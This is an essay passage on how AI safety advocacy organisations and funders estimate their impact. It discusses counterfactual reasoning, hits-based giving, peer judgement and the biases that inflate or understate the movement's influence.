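Most groups report what they can count. ControlAI counts the lawmakers who support its campaign, video funders count minutes of viewing, and training programmes count graduates with jobs. These figures help groups notice when something has stopped working, but using them to estimate impact assumes that none of these results would have happened otherwise. Few groups publish evidence that reflects poorly on their own impact, but BlueDot found that most of its newly recruited graduates would have joined the field anyway, which shows how wrong that assumption can be.

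Funders rely more on judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's giving, has advisers estimate how valuable each further sum would be to each applicant. These estimates at least concern the value of one more grant rather than of the whole movement. A framework in the Stanford Social Innovation Review has funders score proposed campaigns on nine conditions, including favourable timing and effective champions. Such scores may improve a decision, but they describe a campaign's prospects rather than the difference a grant would make, since a campaign with perfect timing might have won without the money. No major AI safety funder seems to have published a full evaluation of its advocacy grants.

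Teles and Schmitt recommend that funders diversify their grants, accept many failures, and judge their grants as a whole over the longest period they can. Open Philanthropy has described its own approach in similar terms since 2016, calling it "hits-based giving". Judging grants this way is difficult in AI safety because there have been few hits. A funder that supported twenty groups and saw two laws pass has too few successes to average out luck, and its judgment of the whole portfolio may depend on how much credit it takes for SB 53. Results that take twenty years would also come too late for people who expect dangerous AI within five.

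Teles and Schmitt would rather judge organisations than individual projects, partly by asking well-informed people to say whom they listen to and trust. They warn that groups competing for money may be too harsh about each other and that friends may be too generous. Both problems are especially likely in the AI safety movement, because it is small and many of its groups depend on the same few donors.

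Several biases inflate estimates of the movement's influence. Advocates have strong reasons to exaggerate their importance, and groups that fail tend to close without writing a report. Officials usually give a polite answer when asked whether a briefing was useful. The movement's opponents can also overstate its influence, because a story about a powerful network is more exciting than one about a few ignored advisers. A charity and its fiercest critic may therefore both be wrong when they agree that it has great influence.

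Public estimates may understate insiders' influence, because an adviser who publicly takes credit for changing a minister's speech is unlikely to be consulted on another. Outsiders can, however, count the people at a rally. An evaluator who uses only public evidence will therefore tend to overrate campaigns compared with private work, while one who interviews insiders may overrate private work.

People can also easily shape imagined alternatives to suit their argument. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that leaders defend their policies by describing the disasters that other choices would have caused. AI companies do this when they say that someone less careful would otherwise have built the same systems, and campaigners do it when they say that a bill would have been weaker without them, though either claim may be true.

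A funder could reduce some of these biases by comparing borderline applicants, as Thomas-Walters proposed for talent programmes. If the campaigns it narrowly rejected win about as many sponsors for their bills as those it narrowly accepted, the grants probably add little, unless the rejected campaigns found money elsewhere.
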